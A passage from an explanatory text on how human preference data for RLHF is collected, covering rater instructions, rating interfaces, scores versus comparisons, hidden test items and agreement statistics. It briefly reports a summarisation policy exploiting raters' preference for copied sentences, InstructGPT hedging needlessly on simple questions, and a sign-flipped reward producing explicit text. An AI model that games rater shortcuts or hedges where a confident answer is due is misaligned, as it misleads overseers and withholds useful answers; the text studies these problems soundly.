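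This doesn't explain why raters also preferred the copying policy's summaries to human-written ones, which they did on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked the first three sentences of the source slightly more than the policy's summaries. The researchers' other explanation is that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this is a quick way to make sure it is accurate. Someone paid to get through many comparisons can recognize a copied sentence much faster than they can verify a paraphrase.

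The two explanations suggest different remedies. If copying was the easiest way to satisfy the instructions, telling raters to mark it down might have been enough. If raters were using copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy, the same instruction would have stopped them from rewarding copied text, but they would still have needed to read the alternatives more carefully. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by asking raters to compare a copied summary with an equally accurate paraphrase. Raters who rely on the shortcut should favour the copy, while careful readers should have no strong preference based on accuracy.

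(It is also hard to reconstruct exactly what raters learned about this. Ziegler and colleagues write that they told raters to penalise redundancy, but their published instructions don't mention it. The point may have come across through the labelled examples.)

In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying methods did badly with their raters on Reddit posts, although none of the six rating criteria forbids copying. Listing "essence" first may have helped raters reject copied text, since the opening sentences of a post often don't convey its main point. But these raters also had more training and feedback, and the researchers had filtered the posts, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. On news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these choices. Raters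 who prefer copied text are therefore not always careless, especially with news stories, which tend to put the main facts first.

### Instructions with side effects

Raters can follow an instruction faithfully and still teach the model something the developer didn't want. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. InstructGPT then sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved, though the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that the instruction led raters to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same.

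Their evaluation instructions also included an example that called for a confident answer. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should point out that the premise is false rather than reply that the reason is unclear. Raters probably need examples of both humble and confident answers, since "be humble" alone doesn't tell them when a confident answer is better.

To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke the model into saying harmful things and to choose the more harmful of two responses. The conversation continued from the chosen response, so it tended to get worse. The instruction suited the researchers' other work on finding a model's weaknesses, but they believe it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to have raters choose the better response instead. A reward model can learn from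 such data which response to avoid, but the conversations contain few examples of a model recovering well from a bad start.

A programming error at OpenAI showed how strongly a reward model can absorb a rule given to raters. Ziegler and colleagues had asked raters to choose the most positive continuation of a story and to treat anything sexually explicit as strongly negative. During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce whatever raters would have liked least. The bug also reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest giving raters a way to halt a training run that has gone wrong.

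### Experiments on what raters see, learn and answer

In all of these cases, several things changed at once or there was no comparison group. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments. The researchers taught participants a simple driving game, including how it awarded points, and then randomly assigned them to groups that received different information, lessons or questions. Everyone within an experiment had learned the same scoring rules, so differences between the groups should come mainly from how the researchers asked for preferences.

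The researchers wanted to know whether they could get people to choose the way the reward model's formula assumes. In the game, each move costs 1 point, a coin is worth 1 and reaching the destination is worth 50. Suppose the car starts five moves from the destination. On path A it drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On path B it drives three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3.

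Someone who counts only the points earned within the clip, called the partial return, will choose A. Christiano and colleagues' formula uses this total. But A leaves the car eight moves from the destination, so its best possible final score is 41, compared with 45 for B. The 4 points lost through bad decisions are A's regret, and B's regret is 0. Someone who judges the quality of the driving will choose B.

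If the formula given earlier converts scores directly into probabilities, a rater who judges by partial return picks A about 88% of the time, and one who judges by regret picks B about 98% of the time. Both raters know the rules of the game and want the car to do well. If the developer assumes partial return but raters judge by regret, the reward model will assign more points to the moves in B than to those in A, although A's moves earned more.

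Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing which path people chose. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to consider partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

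They then trained reward models on each group's choices and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal, which they defined as at least nine-tenths of the way from random to perfect driving. The table compares each group with a control group. In the last two rows, the game also had tunnels that moved the car to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly.

| What the researchers changed | Intended basis for choosing | Did choices shift that way? | Effect on the learned reward |
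|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed partial return | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Displayed regret | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Taught partial return | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Taught regret | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Taught partial return, then switched to a different game | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Taught regret, then switched to a different game | Regret | No | Better |
| Asked about immediate outcomes | Partial return | Slightly | Better |
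| Asked about decision-making | Regret | No significant change | Better |
| Asked which path people would "prefer to start with" (tunnels) | Expected final score | No significant change | Better |
| Asked about decision-making (tunnels) | Regret | No significant change | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers worked well but isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward and wouldn't need raters. Teaching clearly shifted people's choices when they then rated the same game. The lesson on partial return carried over to a new game, but the lesson on regret did not. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the method was too tiring.

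Changing the question is the easiest option and had the smallest effect on choices. Raters can also interpret a question differently than researchers intended. In one case, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to make them think about the expected final score, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

The paper concludes that all the lessons led to better learned rewards, but its own results include an exception. People taught to calculate partial return chose accordingly, yet the reward models trained on their choices did worse than models trained on the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the limited information in such choices, which can fit several different reward functions. For example, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher, so the rater's choice stays the same. But a car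 that then gains a point for each move, instead of losing one, may do best by never arriving.

These experiments were small, with nine or ten people per group, except for the one that displayed numbers, which had about 40 per group. The researchers judged the improvement in the learned rewards by comparing curves and did not run a statistical test. The difference between partial return and regret matters less for a chatbot's single reply, which has no sequence of moves to evaluate. It could matter more for AI agents that work through long tasks, because a rater has to decide whether to reward what an agent has achieved so far or how sensibly it has gone about it.

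In the groups that received no special guidance, people's choices were already closer to regret than to partial return. This suggests that contractors who followed the 2017 instruction to judge only what happened within the clip had to set aside a natural way of judging and choose as the formula assumed they would.

### How much the instructions leave open

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every preference judgement involves interpretation. A rater has to work out what the user wants, decide which principles are relevant, and settle any conflict between them. Principles such as avoiding harm and respecting free speech have no fixed weights relative to each other.

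Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much freedom this gives raters. They took 21 principles, the starting list from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favoured, if either. A pair was a consensus if at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, and a conflict if principles favoured different responses. In the remaining pairs, no principle favoured either response.

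Buyl and colleagues applied this to two public datasets, Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, the human choice went against it 28.9% of the time in the harmlessness data and 14.4% in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call choices that go against the consensus arbitrary.

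That word is too strong for what they measured. The raters had never seen these principles, so they couldn't have ignored them. A consensus might also consist of one principle that favoured a response and 20 that were neutral, and a rater could reasonably care about something else. GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs too. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for its overall preference, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this shows only that it was consistent with its earlier judgements.

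The difference between the datasets is more informative, because the same method produced both figures. Bai and colleagues gave raters little guidance on what counted as harmful, while the PKU dataset specifies categories of harm, such as white-collar crime. These categories may have led raters to make choices that fit common principles more closely. The datasets also differ in raters, prompts and responses, so this is only one possible reason.

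Reward models trained on the harmlessness data disagreed with the consensus about 22% of the time, less often than the people whose judgments they were trained on. Some of the human disagreements were probably random mistakes, which a reward model can't predict and tends to average out. The disagreements that remained are more concerning, because the model has apparently learned them as human preferences.

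### Public guidelines and expert-written rubrics

OpenAI has also published guidance of this kind outside research papers. In February 2023 it released part of its guidelines for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's outputs, covering political and controversial topics, and stated that reviewers should not favour any political group. In May 2024 it published the Model Spec, a longer description of how its models should behave, which it intended to use as guidance for researchers and raters who create training data. Besides weighing one quality against another, the Model Spec ranks the people who give the model orders, which the earlier instructions mostly did not do. Under this ranking, a company building a product on the model can generally overrule the product's users.

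General guidelines have to cover so many kinds of requests that they can't give much detail about any one of them. A rater told to "be accurate" still has to decide which facts matter in an answer about a child's fever. As a way around this, Ziegler and colleagues proposed in 2019 asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

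Expert-written rubrics take this further. An expert reads one request and lists what a good answer to it must contain, as Katya and her colleagues did for Mercor. For the question about fever, a doctor might write that the answer should give the right dose for the child's weight (5 points), name the symptoms that need urgent care (3 points), and use plain language (1 point). If c is 1 when an answer meets a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, and w is the number of points, a simple way to score the answer is

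score = sum of (w × c) / sum of w

An answer with the right dose in plain language scores 6/9, or 0.67. One that lists the urgent symptoms in plain language but gets the dose wrong scores 4/9, or 0.44. If the doctor had given 3 points to the dose and 5 to the symptoms, the second answer would have scored higher. The doctor makes this trade-off before seeing either answer, and the same trade-off applies to every answer the policy writes. Stiennon and colleagues' raters made a new trade-off for each pair, using a ranked list and their own judgment.

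A rubric makes the expert's judgement much easier to inspect than a bare preference does. Another doctor can read it and object that the symptoms deserve more weight. But it also makes omissions more serious. Nobody told Ziegler and colleagues' raters to penalise copying, but a rater who disliked it was free to choose another summary. A judge who scores strictly by a rubric cannot penalise the policy for a fault that the expert failed to anticipate.

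## The rating task and the interface

Raters can record their judgement only in the form that the rating software accepts, whatever the instructions ask them to value. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers interface design more art than science, because few people have studied how small changes affect users. For example, people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

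### What raters can answer

| What the rater records | What the reward model learns from |
|---|---|
| The better of two outputs | One pair |
| The best of four outputs | One choice among four, with the other three in no order |
| A ranking of four to nine outputs | Between 6 and 36 pairs |
| A score for each output | The score itself, or pairs made from a higher-scored and a lower-scored output |
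| The better of two outputs, and by how much | Usually one pair, without the strength |
| A tie | Half a vote for each output, or nothing |
| "Can't tell" or "neither is valid" | Nothing |
| Thumbs up or down on one output | A good or bad label, with no comparison |

A choice between two outputs gives as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing the best of four outputs gives as much as two such answers, and scoring four outputs from 1 to 10 gives as much as about 13. Ranking nine outputs gives only as much as about 18, although it covers 36 pairs, because the order of many pairs follows from others (if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C). These are upper limits, which raters would reach only if they used every possible answer equally often and never made a mistake.

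Some developers also ask how much better the preferred output is, or how sure the rater feels. Stiennon and colleagues used a 9-point confidence scale, and Bai and colleagues used an 8-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Both projects trained the reward model only on which output the rater preferred, so a hesitant choice counted as much as a confident one. Stiennon and colleagues used the confidence ratings to decide which reward model to keep. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which they expected 80% of choices to match the researchers' own, and tested the reward models only on those choices. They kept the unsure choices for training. These were less useful than the confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model worse.

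Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested whether a reward model can make use of the strength of a preference. Their raters said whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better, which the researchers coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. If d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the three losses they compared are

ordinary loss = −log σ(d)

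margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss, which comes from the *Llama 2* project, requires a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss instead counts a strong preference up to three times. If a rater found one response much better and the reward model scores it only 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 when preference strength is ignored, 2.13 with the margin loss and 0.94 with the scaled loss. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs, the reward model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for each of the other two.

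### Ties

Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties, because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences and choose a side. Raters could say that neither response was valid, but not that both were equally good. Ties still occurred when the researchers averaged several raters' answers. If two raters slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other, the average rounded to zero. The researchers left the tied pairs, 22% of the total, out of training.

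Christiano and colleagues allowed ties and considered them informative as long as they weren't too common. Allowing ties matters more when only one person judges each pair. If a rater has to choose between two equally good outputs, the choice is effectively random, and the reward model is trained on it as if it were a real preference. These random choices cancel out over many similar pairs, but a small dataset may not contain enough such pairs.

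### Why early teams dropped scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. They also tested both methods with a simulated rater that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, reward models learned much better from this rater's comparisons than from the exact total reward of each clip. The researchers think this is because rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore help even when the rater makes no mistakes.

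Ziegler and colleagues first used scores from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per judgement, but switched to comparisons. One problem was that two good raters often used the scale differently. One might give three summaries 4, 6 and 9 while another gave them 6, 7 and 8. They agree on the order, but the researchers would have to convert one rater's scores to the other's scale before comparing them.

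The scores also drifted, because raters got used to better outputs as the policy improved and raised their standards. The same summary might get a 7 in the first week and a 5 later, and a reward model trained on both scores would receive contradictory information. When raters compare two summaries instead, they can become stricter about both and still prefer the same one.

Scores also made careless raters harder to catch. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a person could enter those numbers without reading anything and still pass the accuracy check that filtered out bad workers.

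### Are comparisons better data?

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested the common assumption that individual scores and pairwise comparisons are interchangeable. They recruited 33 raters from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of responses from Bai and colleagues' dataset. Each rater scored responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. Two people judged each item. The researchers deliberately did not define "quality".

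The two formats produced similar levels of agreement. Two raters had the same preference 54% of the time when the researchers derived preferences from individual scores, and 59% of the time when the raters compared the responses directly. After correction for chance, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are of higher quality.

However, this doesn't contradict Ziegler and colleagues' main complaint. The students rated a fixed set of responses, so their standards couldn't shift in response to an improving policy. Agreement is also only one measure of quality, and researchers would have to train reward models on both kinds of data to find out which is more useful.

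Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each rater's scores with their direct choices, and the preferences matched only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, but in 12% of cases the rater favoured one response when scoring and the other when comparing. The items on which raters seriously disagreed were also mostly different in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scores and comparisons may measure different things, but people may also often change their minds. The researchers would have needed some raters to repeat the task in the same format to separate the two explanations.

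Wang and colleagues found a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness scores and the strength of preference, compared with 0.55 for the students. But their raters scored both responses and then compared them in the same task, which gave them reason to be consistent. The researchers also averaged several people's judgements, which removes some of the noise.

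Wang and colleagues had scores and comparisons for the same responses, so they could train reward models on each. The best model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained only on comparisons reached 92.7. Chance alone can easily produce a half-point difference on a benchmark of this size, so the two did about equally well. A model trained first on the scores and then on the comparisons reached 93.7, which suggests a modest benefit from combining them.

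Scores and comparisons can each contain information the other lacks. When raters compared responses with the same helpfulness score, 45.5% of the pairs still had a clear winner. Scores, in turn, show how good each response is on its own. Wang and colleagues also converted scores into preferences and found the resulting preferences less useful for training than those raters gave directly.

Individual scores can also help researchers check whether the order of responses on the screen affects choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. They had also tended to give the first response a higher score when they saw it alone, so it was probably better. Wang and colleagues' raters chose the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. They also tended to give the second response a higher score, but they saw both responses while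 scoring, so the order could have influenced the scores as well.

### Length and reading time

Longer material takes longer to judge, but very short material can be inefficient too. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time to understand what was happening in even the shortest clips. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They tried to use the shortest clips in this range, and settled on one to two seconds.

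The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Comparing single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same result. Short clips could also lack context, especially in Atari games. The policy trained on human choices never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing.

With text, the rater has to read the prompt before judging anything. The Reddit posts that Ziegler and colleagues used were up to 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the summaries up to 75. At those lengths, a rater reads 650 tokens to choose between two summaries and 800 to choose among four. Doubling the number of summaries adds only 23% more reading, though the rater also has to keep all four in mind. If a chatbot wrote long answers to one-line questions, doubling the number of answers would nearly double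 the reading.

### Reading aids

Stiennon and colleagues had raters read each summary and write down what it seemed to mean before they saw the original post. Someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. One of the human-written summaries in the dataset began "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which sounds like a couple finally going out together. The post's author had actually spent three years with a girlfriend without ever going on a date, and was about to go on one with someone new. The researchers found the exercise helpful for exposing this kind of ambiguity, but they did not measure its effect on raters' choices.

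Wang and colleagues had raters explain their choices in writing. They then trained one model to write such an explanation before naming the better response, and another to name the better response without explaining. The model that wrote explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and the other scored 90.0. The explanations may still be useful to anyone who wants to understand or check the data. The experiment doesn't show whether having to explain their choices made raters choose more carefully.

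*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested a visual aid at Google. Six trained raters, who had judged summaries for at least six months, had asked for more readable text and a quicker way to see what a summary had in common with its source. In the new interface, clicking a word highlighted it everywhere it appeared in the article and the summaries.

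Average agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one, and raters took longer. But the researchers had also changed the task. Raters using the old interface picked the best of five summaries, while those using the new one chose how many summaries to select and ranked them. The second group was also new to the software, and its agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items. The experiment therefore can't show whether highlighting helped or hurt.

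All six raters said the highlighting was useful, but the software's records showed that one had never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that raters felt they had to praise the tool because the company employed them. Developers who want to know whether an interface works should therefore record what raters do as well as ask their opinions. The records also showed that how often raters changed their top choice was related to how much they agreed with each other, so developers might be able to spot difficult items without asking raters how confident they are.

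Highlighting shared words could also encourage raters to reward copying as a shortcut, which the study didn't test. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' raters probably took this shortcut.

### When the person who asked also judges

Bai and colleagues' raters judged replies to their own messages, while InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to customers' prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the question of whether the same person should write the messages and judge the replies. Someone who expresses an opinion in a question may prefer the answer that agrees with it. A separate judge would have less personal stake, but long conversations would be impractical because the person talking to the model would have to wait for the judge's decision after every reply.

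Chatbot companies can also collect preferences from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know best what they meant by their questions, but have no particular reason to choose carefully. A company can't easily insert test items with known answers, since it doesn't control what users ask.

Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If μ is the share of comparisons in which a careful user would prefer the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

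P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The company can estimate each user's attentiveness from their past choices and discard the data from inattentive users. It first needs a good estimate of μ, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly guessing if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts judge a few dozen comparisons.

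The method needs many choices from each user. In ten comparisons, a fully attentive user would be expected to pick the stronger model seven times, but someone clicking at random would do at least as well 17% of the time. The simplest version also assumes that μ is the same for everybody. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the company would throw away a real preference. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem.

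### Giving raters search engines and AI models

A rater who isn't an expert may be unable to tell whether a confident answer is correct. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much giving raters outside help improves the data. They started with a trained reward model and had the same raters check additional preference data under three conditions. In the first, raters saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the second, they also had AI-written notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what a good response should offer, and how to judge this particular pair. In the third, they followed the full protocol, which added search engines and leading AI models. The researchers then trained a reward model on the results and averaged its scores on a set of benchmarks.

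| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new data | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Model-written notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and AI models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Raters worked on a different set of pairs in each condition so that they wouldn't remember earlier answers. The researchers matched the three sets by type of task, objectivity and controversy, and checked beforehand that reward models trained on them scored within 0.6 points of each other. Differences of that size could come from the data itself, so the gain of 0.4 is too small to mean much, and the advantage of the notes is uncertain. The gain of 3.2 is much less likely to come from the data, although the experiment covered only the first of eight rounds of data collection. Several of the benchmarks also test whether a reward model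 recognises correct answers, which is where a search engine should help most.

Under the full protocol, raters had to use a search engine when checking facts and have an AI model run any code, but they could not leave the decision entirely to a model. For objective questions, models often labeled each response correct or incorrect beforehand, and the rater could consult that label while reading. Judging a pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

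In a related experiment, human checking of the data raised the score by 2.3, while checking by AI models alone raised it by only 0.1. At least in this project, the models available in 2025 were therefore much more useful for assisting raters than for replacing them.

Liu and colleagues also had people and models rejudge pairs that human raters had already checked. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched the earlier labels 81% of the time, and people and models together matched them 87% of the time. On subjective questions, the rates were 76% and 77%, so the tools made almost no difference. The raters who produced the earlier labels had also used AI tools, so if a tool misled raters in the same way both times, the error would count as agreement.

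Assistance can also narrow the range of preferences that raters express. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had to follow set guidelines for each pair, which made the data more consistent but may have excluded minority preferences. The reward model therefore learned partly from criteria for a good response that models had drafted.

### Undisclosed use of AI

A developer that gives raters an AI model knows which model they have and can test its effect, as Liu and colleagues did. If raters secretly ask a chatbot which answer is better, the developer records the chatbot's choice as a human preference. A rule against this is hard to enforce because the rater's click looks the same either way.

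When raters submit a model's choices instead of their own, the harm to the data depends on the task. In Liu and colleagues' check, models working alone matched the earlier labels on 75% of objective questions and 63% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without AI tools. Raters who submitted those models' choices would have made the data worse, especially on subjective questions. Newer models may do better, but the developer would still be paying for human judgements without getting them. The harm may be greater for strength-of-preference ratings than for simple choices, because Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models matched people moderately well on which response was better but poorly on how much better it was.

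Agreement between raters is a poor way to detect whether they are consulting a model, because raters who consult the same model will tend to agree. Suppose that unaided raters agree with each other 72% of the time, that 30% of raters copy one model's choices, and that this model agrees with an unaided rater 68% of the time. Two copiers always agree, so the agreement rate for the whole pool is about 73%. The developer would notice nothing unusual, although 30% of the judgements would be copied from one model, including its mistakes.

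Written explanations offer little protection against raters using chatbots, since a chatbot can write those too. Records of how people use the interface, like the ones Gooding and colleagues collected, might reveal more. A rater who never scrolls through a long answer and always responds after the same short delay may not be reading it, but could equally be guessing or using a chatbot.

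## Training raters, monitoring them and measuring agreement

Once raters start work, developers have to teach them the task, find out who is doing it badly, and notice if anyone's standards change. They mostly do this by comparing a rater's choices with those of researchers, trusted raters or the rest of the pool, and treating a mismatch as a possible mistake.

### Practice and feedback

Stiennon and colleagues kept teaching their raters long after the paid practice stage. About 10–20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool that other raters judged too. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate agreement rates, and showed raters cases of disagreement so they could improve. Occasionally the researchers did the task themselves to see how well each rater agreed with them. Raters could ask questions and discuss hard comparisons with each other in a shared chat room. The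 researchers held office hours and had one-on-one video calls with some raters about points of disagreement. They kept good raters for the whole project and fired the worst ones.

Two raters who have talked through a hard case will probably judge similar cases the same way. Their agreement is useful if the conversation cleared up a misunderstanding, but they will also agree if one of them gave in. Discussion can raise agreement considerably. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed.

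The WebGPT researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones, which gave them a common standard. Bai and colleagues monitored their raters much less closely. They invited their selected MTurk workers to a Slack channel, mainly to check that the pay was fair and to hear about problems, and measured agreement only afterwards.

Practice with feedback is still common. Before rating videos for the benchmark *MultiWorldBench* (2026), each rater completed 30 practice items and went over any wrong or ambiguous answers with the researchers.

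### Hidden test items

Gold-label items are questions that researchers or trusted raters have already answered. Developers mix them into ordinary work so that raters don't know when they are being tested. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of crowd workers' performance over time, gave workers sets of 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a description matched part of an image. Three questions in each set had known answers, and the researchers rejected a set if the worker did too badly on them.

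Someone who guesses will get all three questions in a set right one time in eight, so a developer learns more by combining results over many sets. Even with 30 gold-label items, a rater whose true accuracy is 80% will usually score between 65% and 95%. The image questions took about four minutes per set, so a worker would answer 30 gold-label items in about 40 minutes. A WebGPT rater, at ten minutes per comparison, would need five hours for 30 comparisons.

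Scale AI's automated system for Ziegler and colleagues kept a running estimate of how well each freelancer did on hidden test items, and varied the number of these items partly according to its confidence in that freelancer. Scale had built the test items from the original language model's outputs, so they looked just like the real work at first, but the real work began to look different as training changed the policy. An observant freelancer could then have spotted the test items and taken care only on those, though the researchers don't report that anyone did.

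The items came only from cases in which several trusted raters had agreed, so, like the easy screening tests, they showed little about how raters handled close calls. They could also have reinforced the bad habit of favouring copied sentences. If the trusted raters preferred these because they were easy to verify, a freelancer who disliked copying would have scored worse. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the quality checks missed raters who were mainly looking for copied text.

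Scale had to change its usual quality systems considerably to return answers fast enough. The main weakness was that a poor rater's choices could still reach the reward model before the rater was identified. For example, if one item in ten is a test item and the system needs 20 test answers to identify a poor rater, that person will have judged 180 real comparisons by then. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered that quality had dropped only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after.

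They concluded that it would be better to collect comparisons in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains, as Stiennon and colleagues did a year later. The drawback is that this somewhat delays training the reward model on the policy's latest behaviour.

Hidden tests also cost money. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a short training run can easily produce more test answers and discarded work than the comparisons it needs. Developers can spread this cost by finding consistently good raters and using them for several tasks.

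### Accepting or rejecting a batch

When a vendor manages the raters, the developer can inspect a sample of each batch and send back work that isn't good enough. Researchers at Peking University did this for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training models to give safer answers. The vendor, AIJet, first reviewed each batch from its 70 raters. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled judgements. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before they could reject it.

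The raters had all scored at least 90% on an entry test, but at first they agreed with the researchers on only 60–70% of the real work. The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently requested several face-to-face meetings. Agreement rose to 88–92% over two months.

The researchers attribute much of the agreement to a change in the task. At first, raters judged whether an answer was harmless and ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in a single step. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counted as harmful, and about how an assistant should treat subjects such as gun control. The researchers then split the task into two stages, in which raters first checked for 14 specific kinds of harm and then ranked the answers. Agreement rose by about 15%.

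Some of this increase may come from agreement by chance. Most answers contain no harm of any given kind, and two people who each say "no" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of answers by chance. If the researchers counted each yes-or-no judgement separately, agreement would have risen even if nobody understood the task better. The raters also had two months of practice, and the researchers discussed their questions with AIJet almost daily, so the new format doesn't account for all of the increase.

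A sample gives only a rough idea of a batch's quality. If researchers check 50 items and require 90% agreement, a batch with a true agreement rate of 88% will pass 44% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% will fail 21% of the time. A developer who wants to tell such batches apart reliably has to check many more items.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) used the same 10% sample and 90% threshold. Both research teams considered 100% agreement unrealistic and too expensive, and warned that aiming for it could add their own biases to the data.

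The rule for *MultiWorldBench* is similar but specifies what happens to rejected work. The researchers inspect 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of those judgements are wrong, a different rater redoes the whole batch.

### Checking for drifting standards

A pool's standards can shift as new raters join and experienced ones change their minds. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches comparisons between a human-written summary and one from a model trained only to imitate such summaries. They tracked how often raters preferred each. Since neither source changed, a change in this rate would suggest that the raters' standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant.

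This check can miss small changes, because with 200 such comparisons in a batch, the rate could move by up to 7 percentage points through chance alone. The check can also miss a change that affects both kinds of summary equally. For example, if raters became stricter about grammar and both sources made the same number of mistakes, the rate would stay the same.

Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between some of their models' Elo scores than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how they generated responses, but thought that the pool of raters might also have changed, or that raters might have come to expect more after talking to better models. Raters who had done the task many times may also have moved on to more unusual topics, because the researchers discouraged repetition.

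A rater who speeds up over several weeks may just be getting used to the task, so developers should be careful about treating speed as a warning sign. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, experienced workers completed the image questions 25% faster than novices.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters' agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

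Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected if each rater picked each option as often as they actually did, but without looking at the item. If one rater picks the left-hand response 60% of the time and the other picks it 70% of the time, pₑ is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative if the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

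When all options are equally likely, chance agreement (pₑ) is 1 divided by the number of options. Agreement of 73% on two options therefore gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.46, while 46% on four options gives (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.28. Much of the 27-percentage-point gap between the raw rates comes from the number of options.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. If raters record how strongly they prefer a response, a developer may want to count opposite choices as worse than a difference in strength. Quadratic weighted kappa does this by weighting each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", two raters at opposite ends are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement.

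Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if different people judge different items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. If the squared difference averages 1 between scores for the same item and 2 between scores from anywhere in the dataset, alpha is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

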